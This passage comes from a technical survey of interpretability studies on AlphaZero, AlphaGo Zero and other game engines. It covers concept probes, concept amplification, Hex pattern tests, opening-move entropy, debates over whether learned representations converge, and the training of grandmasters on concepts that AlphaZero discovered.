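where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector, $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. They settled on $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the push very gentle. If the activations have a length of 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the formula shrinks them to a length of 80 and adds a vector of length 0.2 in the direction of the concept. The network then finishes its computation from the altered activations, and the test is whether the policy's favourite move solves the puzzle, with no search to help it.

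Amplifying a concept improved the policy's results on puzzles with that theme, and vectors that had done better on the held-back positions gave larger improvements. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the concept than a probe's score, because changing the activations changed the moves, which wouldn't happen if the network ignored that direction. Amplifying a concept too much makes play worse. When Schut and colleagues tuned the strength $\beta$ on two themes, the score in the policy branch fell from 59 at $\beta = 0.01$ to 40 at $\beta = 2$.

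It is less clear what the vectors represent. Each one separates good lines from bad lines, so it might partly represent a favourable position and only partly a concept such as knight outposts or open files. Pushing the network towards whatever its search prefers could easily help it solve puzzles. It would help to know whether the outpost vector improves results more on outpost puzzles than on open-file puzzles, and whether a push of the same length in a random direction has any effect. The vectors also came from the same collection of puzzles used to measure the improvement, so the benefit might be smaller on unfamiliar positions.

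Schut and colleagues also looked for Stockfish's concepts with this method, with uneven results. On average, the vectors gave the right order in about three quarters of test comparisons, compared with about half expected from a random direction. Accuracy for one side's mobility reached 100 per cent in some cases. Accuracy for imbalance ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on the layer and version, which is consistent with the difficulty of detecting it late in the network with the earlier probes.

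### Testing concepts in Hex

Hex allows a more direct check on whether an engine can use a concept. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to build a chain between a different pair of opposite edges. There are no captures or draws. A basic concept is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can still connect the stones by filling the other.

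In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied an engine trained by AlphaZero's method to play Hex on a 9 by 9 board. They tested 21 of its checkpoints for nine concepts taken from guides for human players. For each concept they generated 2,500 boards. The boards without the concept had as many pieces as those with it, but the relevant pieces were scattered, so a probe couldn't succeed just by counting.

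Their control is also stricter than the random targets used for chess. They scrambled the boards by rearranging the cells the same way each time. A scrambled board contains the same information, but its patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The researchers subtracted a probe's accuracy on scrambled boards from its accuracy on normal ones, and counted only the difference as evidence about the network. The engine's concepts passed this test, with somewhat higher scores when completing the pattern would win the game at once.

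The researchers then built 100 boards for each useful pattern. On each board, the engine would win if it handled the pattern correctly and lose if it didn't. In the bridge test, White plays into one of the bridge's two cells and Black must answer in the other. By the end of training, the engine could use all of these patterns to win. Other tests covered cells that can't affect the result, whoever fills them. For these, the researchers had the engine play on against itself and checked whether it wasted a move there.

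The engine's test results improved about halfway through training, and the search passed the tests before the policy did. One would expect this order because the policy is trained to match the search's choice of moves, although the network could have learned the concepts first through its value output and passed them on to the search. The policy also began to give the correct moves noticeably higher probabilities before it ranked them first, so it seems to have learned parts of a concept before it could act on it.

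Lovering and colleagues found that an AlphaZero network trained on Hex represents immediately winning patterns most clearly in its final layers and longer-term patterns in its middle layers. The chess network's representation of threats and imbalance similarly weakens in its later layers. In both games, the last layers may keep mainly what the next move depends on.

The tests show what the engine can do, but they don't connect its success to the activations that the probes read. The researchers didn't check whether the engine misplays a bridge on the same boards where the probe fails to detect one. Every pattern tested was also about to complete a winning chain, so an engine might pass by following a general rule about blocking the opponent's chain. But its success rates differed somewhat between patterns, which a single rule wouldn't easily explain. Together with the amplification experiment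 in chess, the Hex results make it likely that self-play engines use at least some of the human concepts they contain.

### Looking beyond a prepared list

A probe can only find concepts that someone has thought to look for. If researchers test 200 human concepts and find most of them, they still don't know how much of the network's activity those concepts explain. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which doesn't need a list of concepts. It automatically finds recurring patterns in the activations and approximates the 256 activations for each square as a sum of a few of them. They used 36 patterns per layer, or 720 in all, and tried to interpret them by looking at example positions.

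Some of the patterns found in AlphaZero's network were understandable. One group showed where pieces could move diagonally. In the first layer, it covered moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appeared in later layers, as expected given the network's small filters. Another pattern seemed to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen. But the researchers couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. The method might have used the wrong number of patterns, or the patterns might be too complex to interpret alone. The probes have therefore shown that the network contains many human concepts, but not that it consists mainly of them.

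Researchers can also take concepts from what people say about a game instead of from a programmer's list. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 9,524 Go games with 458,182 comments from volunteers who had reviewed the games for weaker players. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term.

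The study compared two networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 recorded games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger open-source engine that learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Given one position whose comment contains a given word and one whose comment doesn't, the scores below measure how often a probe ranks the first higher. Guessing gives 0.5.

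| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | An attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | The opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | A repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | A threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The two networks' scores across all the words have a correlation of 0.97, and ELF OpenGo scored slightly higher than the imitation network on most Go terms. This suggests that an engine doesn't have to copy players' moves to acquire the concepts they talk about. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the networks also differ in strength, design and input. For example, the imitation network received information about ko directly, while ELF OpenGo received a partial history of the game.

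Comments are also a noisy guide to concepts. Reviewers often don't mention an atari that both players can see, and a probe might predict "fuseki" just from how empty the board is. Tomlin and colleagues included the raw board among the layers they tested, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the network has computed anything. It helps that Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one with the same design. The terms were most predictable in later layers, while simple patterns such as walls of stones were clearest in early ones. The researchers don't claim that either network uses these concepts to choose its moves.

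### A different pattern in a chess transformer

Lomasov and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that a chess network's concepts become less human as it gets closer to choosing a move. However, their transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from self-play.

The researchers tested six themes from the Strategic Test Suite at four of the transformer's 18 layers. Their probes were about 70 to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". As with threats in AlphaZero, though, the network may no longer be using the concept by then, or may encode it in a way that a simple probe can't detect.

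Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network that reads the whole layer, but it did worse than the simple ones. For knight outposts it was 62 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for a concept vector. A more flexible probe should be able to match a simpler one if it has enough examples, but the collection has only about 100 positions per theme. The low score is therefore probably due to a shortage of data, and is weak evidence about what the deeper layers contain.

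The study's other main result is that probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960, the variant with a shuffled starting position. Experts labelled 240 positions for this test, 40 for each theme. Lomasov and colleagues conclude from the drop in accuracy that the transformer relies on memorised patterns. They put the drop at 10 to 20 per cent, but their detailed results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points. For knight outposts, the concept vector's accuracy fell from 84 to 72 per cent, still well above chance. Some of the drop may come from the probes, which had never been fitted to Chess960 positions.

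AlphaZero's results on the same puzzles are quite different. Schut and colleagues report 92 per cent accuracy in the last layer before the network splits, where a general drift away from human concepts should be most visible. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one method compares lines of play and the other compares single positions. Still, at least in AlphaZero, strategic themes that people use to teach chess remain easy to find just before the network chooses a move.

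## Why human-like concepts appear without human games

McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in a network that had never trained on a human game. One explanation is that chess itself rewards those concepts. A side that is a rook ahead usually wins, whoever is playing, so any strong player has to keep track of material. A sheltered king and active pieces also help win games, though less reliably.

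Another explanation is that people designed the engine in ways that favour human ideas. The input is a grid in the shape of the board, each filter covers neighbouring squares, and the search looks ahead one move at a time, roughly as a person does. These choices give the engine almost no information about how people play, but they could make some concepts easier to learn than others.

Human-like concepts may also appear because the measurement favours them. McGrath and colleagues' probes tested for concepts that people had already named, in positions from human games, so they couldn't have found a concept that no human has.

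All three explanations could be partly true, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Another seed, same design | A very different design | Comparisons that need no list of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game rewards these concepts | Same concepts | Same concepts | Play resembles human play |
| The design steers the network | Same concepts | Different concepts | Play resembles human play only with a similar design |
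| The measurement favours human concepts | Same concepts | Same concepts, if the tests are the same | Little resemblance |

McGrath and colleagues' second training run produced much the same concepts as the first, but all three explanations predict that. Opening moves test the measurement explanation better, because researchers can read the engine's preferences from its policy without a probe.

### Five centuries of first moves

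White has 20 legal first moves. To compare AlphaZero's choices with people's, McGrath and colleagues used entropy, which measures in bits how widely a set of choices is spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$. A player who always opens with the same move has an entropy of 0. Choosing equally between two moves gives 1 bit, and choosing equally among four gives 2 bits. Uneven choices give less than equal choices among the same number of moves. For example, a player who picks one move 94 per cent of the time and another 6 per cent has an entropy of 0.33 bits. The value $2^H$ is the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

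| Player | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81, 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0, 8.1 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

Human players' first moves became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less varied during training. In the oldest recorded games, White nearly always began with 1.e4, moving the king's pawn two squares. The queen's pawn move 1.d4 became slightly more popular in the early twentieth century, and more flexible moves such as 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 became more common later. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and gradually discarded most of them.

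This difference is weaker evidence about chess knowledge than it might seem. A network with random parameters spreads its probability evenly across moves because it hasn't learned anything yet, whereas the earliest game in the human sample dates from 1475, when the players surely knew that a queen is worth more than a pawn. If people ever went through a stage of trying everything, they left no record of it. The sample also contains only 135 games from 1400 to 1800.

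The final figures aren't quite comparable either. AlphaZero's training games included random noise and random move choices, which kept some probability on every first move, even the bad ones. Human players have a reason to vary their openings regardless of move quality, since a predictable player is easier to prepare for.

For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero gave every opening move roughly equal probability. The probabilities of 1.e4 and 1.d4 then rose quickly, and 1.e4 became established within about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the training. Four standard human replies to 1.e4 (the pawn moves c5, c6, e5 and e6) started with a combined probability of 20 per cent, as any four of Black's 20 legal moves would if all were equally likely, and rose to 80 per cent. By 60,000 steps, the engine had a recognisable set of standard openings.

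The measurement explanation does not easily explain AlphaZero's preference for 1.e4, because the first-move figures cover every legal move and so don't depend on anyone's choice of concepts. The game explanation accounts for it easily, because some first moves lead to better positions and both people and AlphaZero found them.

Material became important to the network's evaluation between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, just before the standard openings appeared. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a good opening brings a tangible advantage only once the network can roughly estimate what the pieces are worth. The exact step counts matter less than this order, because they depend on settings such as how often self-play switches to a newer network.

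### The Ruy Lopez in four training runs

Tomašev, one of McGrath's co-authors, wanted to know whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started again. He told Doggers in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that nobody can rerun human history, but DeepMind can retrain AlphaZero as often as it likes.

In the Ruy Lopez, both sides advance their king's pawns and bring out a knight, and White's bishop then attacks Black's knight (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5). Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, a pawn move that challenges the bishop. The main alternative is 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which brings out the other knight. The table shows the policy's probabilities for three replies after a million steps, in four runs that differed only in their seeds.

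| Run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 93.5% |

Black has about 30 legal moves here, and the same two took more than 93 per cent of the probability in every run. Which of the two got the higher probability was down to chance. According to McGrath and colleagues, there isn't a major theoretical difference between them, so the engine has little reason to favour either.

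Self-play could easily turn a small early preference for one move into a large one. If the policy gives one reply a slightly higher prior, the search visits it more, and those visits become the next training target. Two equally good moves could end up with priors of 90 and 5 per cent this way, although the researchers didn't test this mechanism. Four runs are also too few to estimate how often each reply becomes the preferred one.

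The human preference for 3...a6 may have been a similar accident. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, but it became very fashionable after Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov. The AlphaZero runs that chose the Berlin had no tradition to overcome and settled on it soon after learning the basics.

If concepts work like opening moves, every strong player should learn the ones that have a large effect on winning, such as material and king safety, while those with a small effect could vary between training runs. The Ruy Lopez makes this a reasonable guess, but the opening results can't confirm it, and McGrath and colleagues didn't compare human and machine play in this way for middlegames or endgames.

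### Which skills come first

Kramnik's judgement of the early checkpoints is also evidence against the measurement explanation, because he arrived at the same order as the measurements before seeing them. McGrath and colleagues were surprised at how easily he spotted recurring themes in the games.

This check is only partly independent. Kramnik thinks in human concepts, so he would tend to describe any improvement in those terms. He could also usually tell from a complete game who won, and explaining a defeat is easier than predicting one. Still, he could have named many other weaknesses, and he is unlikely to have picked the same order by luck.

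Kramnik had the impression that AlphaZero, like many people, learned tactics before positional play. McGrath and colleagues suggest an explanation based on search. Positional plans take many moves to produce an advantage, so the engine has to search deeper to detect their value. A high-entropy policy spreads the search's simulations over many candidate moves, which leaves few for searching deeper.

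A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. If a search of $N$ simulations spreads evenly over the equivalent of $2^H$ moves at every turn, it covers a depth of about

$$d = \frac{\log_2 N}{H}$$

half-moves. With 800 simulations and an entropy of 4.32 bits, this is 2.2 half-moves, enough to see a capture and the reply. At 2.8 bits, it is 3.4, and at 1.5 bits it is 6.4. A real search doesn't spread evenly and follows promising lines much further, but it too gets deeper as the policy becomes more selective.

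If this account is right, the resemblance to human learning comes partly from the engine's design. Like the engine, people look ahead move by move and can't follow every line, so they learn short tactics before long plans. An engine that didn't search might learn in a different order.

The slightly larger Elo gains in tactical games give this order less support than they seem to. Quiet openings lead to more draws, which pull the estimated gap down. The picture changes if one counts only the games that somebody won:

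| Match | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Later version's share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 v. 64,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 95% |
| 32,000 v. 64,000 steps | Quiet | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 98% |
| 64,000 v. 128,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 81% |
| 64,000 v. 128,000 steps | Quiet | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 91% |

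By this count the later version was more dominant in the quiet games. Neither way of treating draws is obviously right, so we can't tell from these matches whether tactics came first.

### Corner sequences and ladders in Go

AlphaGo Zero's training gives a similar comparison for Go. Silver and colleagues published games from three stages of its three-day run. After three hours it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it could handle influence, territory and the life and death of groups. By 70 hours its games involved several battles at once, and the published one ended in a half-point win.

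Silver and colleagues also looked for joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and reported when five of them first occurred in AlphaGo Zero's training. A first occurrence is weak evidence, because the engine played 4.9 million games and a sequence might come up once by accident. The sequences it played most often are more informative. At ten hours, the one it played most often was a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner on the third line from both edges. This invasion is also common in professional games, but the engine later switched to a variation that professionals hadn't known.

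AlphaGo Zero discovered a human sequence on its own and later moved on from it. This fits the game explanation if the human sequence was good but not the best available. It fits less well with the idea that the design favours human ideas, since AlphaGo Zero had the same design when it moved on. Silver and colleagues also found that a network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, even though it was a much weaker player.

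In their blog post, Silver and Hassabis describe the engine as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. That claim goes further than the evidence, which is five corner sequences and an expert's reading of some games. Go players naturally notice the ideas they have names for, so the expert's reading is open to the same objection as a list of human concepts.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, which surprised the researchers and is harder to attribute to the observers. A ladder can zigzag across the whole board, but people learn it early because each move is simple and forced.

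The engine's design may explain why ladders, which are so easy for people, were so hard for it to learn. Information about a stone in the far corner has to pass through many layers, and a search has to follow a long line of moves before it reaches the result. Silver and colleagues don't test this explanation. The game makes ladders worth learning for both people and the engine, but the way each learner works probably affected when it learned them.

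Training a very different kind of network by self-play and probing it for the same concepts would be a cleaner test of the design explanation. The chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied has a different design, but its training used human data, so it can't settle the question.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some AI safety researchers see AlphaZero as evidence for John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post arguing against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some simple summaries of the world keep the information needed for prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. The usual example is the temperature of a gas, which replaces an enormous number of facts about individual molecules. In chess, material would be a good candidate because it reduces the pieces on the board to a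 single number that helps to predict the result dozens of moves later.

In *Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, Mini (2022) applied the hypothesis to McGrath and colleagues' results. AlphaZero had no human data and still learned abstractions that people can interpret fairly well, as the hypothesis predicts.

Chess, however, is an easy case for shared concepts, because people invented the game and its rules give every player the same pieces, squares and goal. AlphaZero's input gives bishops their own grids, so it didn't have to discover that a bishop is a useful unit. A system that learns about the physical world has to learn what counts as an object. AlphaZero's agreement with people about king safety is therefore only modest evidence that such a system would share human concepts.

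A 2026 post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, makes the weaker claim that learners under similar pressures may arrive at similar abstractions, but only while they also have enough of their structure in common. It compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately because both had to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea but look quite different because they have no backbone. One commenter expects systems trained on something like chess to share many representations, but expects representations to depend more on the path of learning in a game such as *Age of Empires*, where there are many ways to divide up the world.

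This version fits the evidence from self-play better. It allows both the game and the engine's design to influence what is learned, so we would expect exceptions like the late learning of ladders. It is also harder to refute, since a failure to converge can always be blamed on some difference between the learners. Another commenter argues that the important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal. If so, the two hypotheses are closer than the post suggests.

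The post also describes how a model's concepts can match human ones less closely than they seem to. An ordinary image classifier recognises apples about as well as people do, yet a barely visible change to the picture can make it label the apple a toaster. Its concept of an apple matches the human one on normal photographs but differs from it on other images. Classifiers that have to give consistent answers at several image resolutions behave much more like people. The changes that fool them tend to alter what people see too, such as by making a cloud look like a mountain.

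AlphaZero's concept of king safety could have the same weakness. McGrath and colleagues fitted and tested their probes only on human games, which leaves out positions that AlphaZero might reach but people rarely do. Stockfish's code can compute king safety for any legal position, so researchers could run the same test on AlphaZero's own games. If the probes did much worse there, the measurement explanation would become much more plausible.

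### Do different networks converge?

The closest parallel to this debate outside games is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when one learns from images and another from text. Researchers test it by running the same inputs through two networks and scoring how similar their activations are.

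Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many of these scores rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common. Suppose that two networks have $d_x$ and $d_y$ activations, which are independent of each other and scaled to a variance of 1. Over $n$ inputs, the expected total of the squared covariances between them is

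$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

when one would hope for zero. Wider networks therefore look more alike by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two networks with 20 layers each offer 400 chances to find one.

Their correction is to shuffle the inputs for one network, so that its activations for a picture, for example, are paired with the other network's activations for an unrelated caption. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is due to chance. They repeat this many times and count only similarity above a threshold set by the shuffled scores. When the original study reported the best match over all layers, they also take the best match in each shuffle.

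After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the activations disappeared, but some agreement about neighbours remained. For each input, one can list the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations in each network and calculate the fraction that the lists share. Chance gives an overlap of $k/(n-1)$, or 1 per cent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, however wide the networks are. The measured overlap stayed well above chance, although the networks didn't agree on how far apart the neighbours were.

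AlphaZero's probe results don't have the width problem, because the researchers scored the probes on new positions, where chance patterns don't help. But the distinction between neighbours and distances may still be useful for chess, since AlphaZero could group positions by king exposure the same way a grandmaster does but give that exposure a different weight.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers in the wider debate don't agree on what the networks are supposed to be converging to, and that better performance goes with greater similarity only when similarity is measured using neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure doesn't show that two systems represent the same thing. If some activations rise whenever a king is exposed or a queen is about to be captured, they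 might represent either condition or both together, and the same pattern in another network would be just as ambiguous.

These studies cover image and text networks, most of which learn from material that people made, so they can't show what self-play does. But they make it harder than it was in 2022 to defend the strong reading of AlphaZero's results, that any capable learner ends up representing its world in the same way.

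### When people learn from the engine

People have also been learning from these engines, which complicates any comparison with human play. Kramnik told Doggers that human ways of learning chess might be quite limited and that AlphaZero could help expand them. Schut and colleagues tried this by extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters. According to a blogger on the chess site Lichess, each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles and did better after studying AlphaZero's solutions, though the blogger questions how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts.

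There is less evidence about what people have adopted from engines in serious games. The Go site 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* shows the professional Jiang Weijie apparently following a line that AlphaGo Master had invited. This is an enthusiast's reading of a single game, and Master was itself first trained on human games. The example makes copying plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

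When people copy an engine, their play becomes more like its own, so a comparison with recent games would overstate how much the two discovered independently. A fair human baseline for AlphaZero should end before its first games appeared in December 2017. For Go, it should end before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016. McGrath and colleagues compare continuations in the Ruy Lopez using grandmaster games from the previous 30 years, a period that extends past December 2017, and they acknowledge that players in recent years have also had help from conventional engines.

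Most of the chess evidence passes this test, because the human concepts in it predate AlphaZero and so can't have come from it. The human entropy of 1.87 bits is for the end of the twentieth century, and Kramnik's success with the Berlin came 17 years before AlphaZero. The Strategic Test Suite dates from 2014, and programmers wrote Stockfish 8's evaluation code before AlphaZero had played a game.

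## What only the engine knows and what only humans know

Probes for concepts that people have already named can only find knowledge that humans and the engine share. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their 2023 paper, looked for knowledge that people lack. They write $M$ for what the machine knows and $H$ for what humans know, counting both concepts and the abilities that come with them. This gives three regions:

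| Region | Who has the knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $M \cap H$ | Humans and the engine | A sheltered king helps to win games |
| $M - H$ | Only the engine | A plan that AlphaZero finds and top grandmasters miss |
| $H - M$ | Only humans | A ring of Go stones is in danger, although a superhuman engine rates it as safe |

The best-known example of machine-only knowledge is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. But AlphaGo had first learned from human games, so the move is poor evidence of what an engine discovers without them. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned only from self-play.

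### A vector for a plan

A chess plan takes several moves, so a single position rarely reveals it. Schut and colleagues first found vectors for known themes, such as the knight outpost, by comparing lines of play from puzzles on each theme. To find unknown concepts, they took positions from AlphaZero's games and used the search's rankings in place of human labels.

After a search there is one line of play that AlphaZero likes best, and many branches that it valued less or visited less. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be a layer's activations after $t$ half-moves of the chosen line, and $\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^-$ the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. The method looks for a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that solves

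$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_t^+ \;\ge\; \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

$T$ is the length of the chosen line. $\tilde{T}$ is the last step at which a rejected line may branch off, usually $T-5$, so that the alternative has time to develop. Minimising the norm $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$, the same kind of penalty the chess probes used, drives most of the vector's entries to zero. A vector of all zeros would meet these conditions as written, so a working version must also require a minimum gap between the two scores.

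Suppose that a layer has only three activations, and the required gap is 1:

| Half-move | Chosen line | Rejected line | Score of chosen line | Score of rejected line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (4, 4, 2) | (1, 5, 2) | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0, 0). It gives no weight to the second and third activations, so the candidate concept is whatever the first one responds to.

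Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They discard pairs of lines that the search rates almost equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

To favour advanced ideas, the researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, ranked different moves first in their policies. The stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, so the two are close in strength, and their differences arose late in training.

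They also had to decide which layers to examine, so they compared the rank of the activations from AlphaZero's games with the rank from grandmasters' games. The rank is the number of independent directions in a set of activations. If one position's activations are the sum of two others', including it doesn't raise the rank. The comparison used 17,184 positions, more than any layer has activations, so the number of positions didn't limit the rank.

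| Source of the positions | Network input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

The network's representations of AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than those of human games, by about 5 per cent in layer 19, the last layer before the network splits, and about 3 per cent in layer 23, which belongs to the policy branch. The input ranks are nearly equal, so greater variety in the positions themselves doesn't seem to explain the difference.

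The extra 412 directions at layer 19 are the difference between two totals, and not necessarily 412 things that humans don't know, because grandmasters' games might also produce directions that AlphaZero's games lack. The network also trained on games like its own, so it could easily have learned to make finer distinctions among those positions than among human ones. The ranks are therefore weak evidence that there are new concepts, though they are a reasonable guide to where to look for them.

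### Two filters

Many vectors that satisfy the inequalities are useless. Some represent a concept people already know, and others fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each vector captured something another player could learn.

For each candidate, they collected prototypes: other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. They then picked a student from AlphaZero's saved checkpoints, taking the latest one whose favourite move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20 per cent of the test positions. This student could play chess but apparently didn't know the concept. They trained it on some of the prototypes with the loss

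$$\text{loss}(\pi_s) = \sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x), \pi_s(x)\big)$$

where $\pi_t$ and $\pi_s$ are the policies of teacher and student. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. The test was how often the student chose the teacher's move on prototypes that it hadn't trained on.

Any student might improve by copying a stronger player, so the researchers trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. In some cases, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach.

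The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. This suggests that the prototypes are unusually good teaching material in general, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to one specific concept.

This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The next one measured novelty, by comparing how well each vector could be rebuilt from the main directions in the activations of human games and of AlphaZero's games:

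$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_i^{h}$ are directions from human games, $\mathbf{u}_i^{a}$ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is the number of directions the reconstruction may use. If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the novelty score is 0.08. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left by the first filter, so about 17 of every thousand original candidates survived both.

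The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. Any positive score passes, and the filter uses only AlphaZero's activations. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should rebuild them better than directions from human games. Running the same procedure on vectors found in grandmasters' games would show how much of the score comes from the source of the positions.

A grandmaster can also understand a plan without playing it. A well-known plan that players consider slightly too risky will be missing from their games, so it may look like machine-only knowledge.

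### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 as White's ninth move, which brings out a bishop and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero's move was 9.Bg5, which attacks from a more advanced square and provokes the pawn move 9...h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, so White has used an extra move to get a black pawn from h7 to h6.

AlphaZero's calculations continue 10.Be3 O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4. Black's knight move opens a bishop's attack on White's queen. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, and play continues 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of 3 points on the usual count, and has no immediate win. Yet White stands better, because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if that pawn were still on h7.

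Players often provoke a pawn move to create a weakness, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that these ideas aren't new and say the novelty is in the combination.

The other puzzle they print for this concept is similar. AlphaZero begins with the quiet queen move 21.Qd2 and later pushes a pawn to b4 as a sacrifice, right in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the pawn advance "not natural". The researchers admit that it isn't obvious why these two positions are examples of the same concept. They found that the concept's vector was related to the known concepts of space and recapturing pieces, which fit both positions but would also fit many others.

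A blogger on Lichess has a simpler explanation for why the grandmaster missed 9.Bg5, which is that AlphaZero is better at calculation. Strong players often know the idea and may even notice it in the position, but overlook a critical move several steps into the variation. They may also find it harder to weigh several ideas against each other than to think of them.

The researchers selected positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed in their policies, before any search, so the difference between the versions lies in what the networks had learned. But a policy is trained to imitate the results of earlier searches, so it could have absorbed thousands of particular calculations without learning any general idea. The best evidence for a general idea would be that people could learn it from a few examples and use it in other positions.

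### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested this with four of the world's best players, whom Lichess names as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the study phase and which came after. The published results don't identify the players.

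| Player | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
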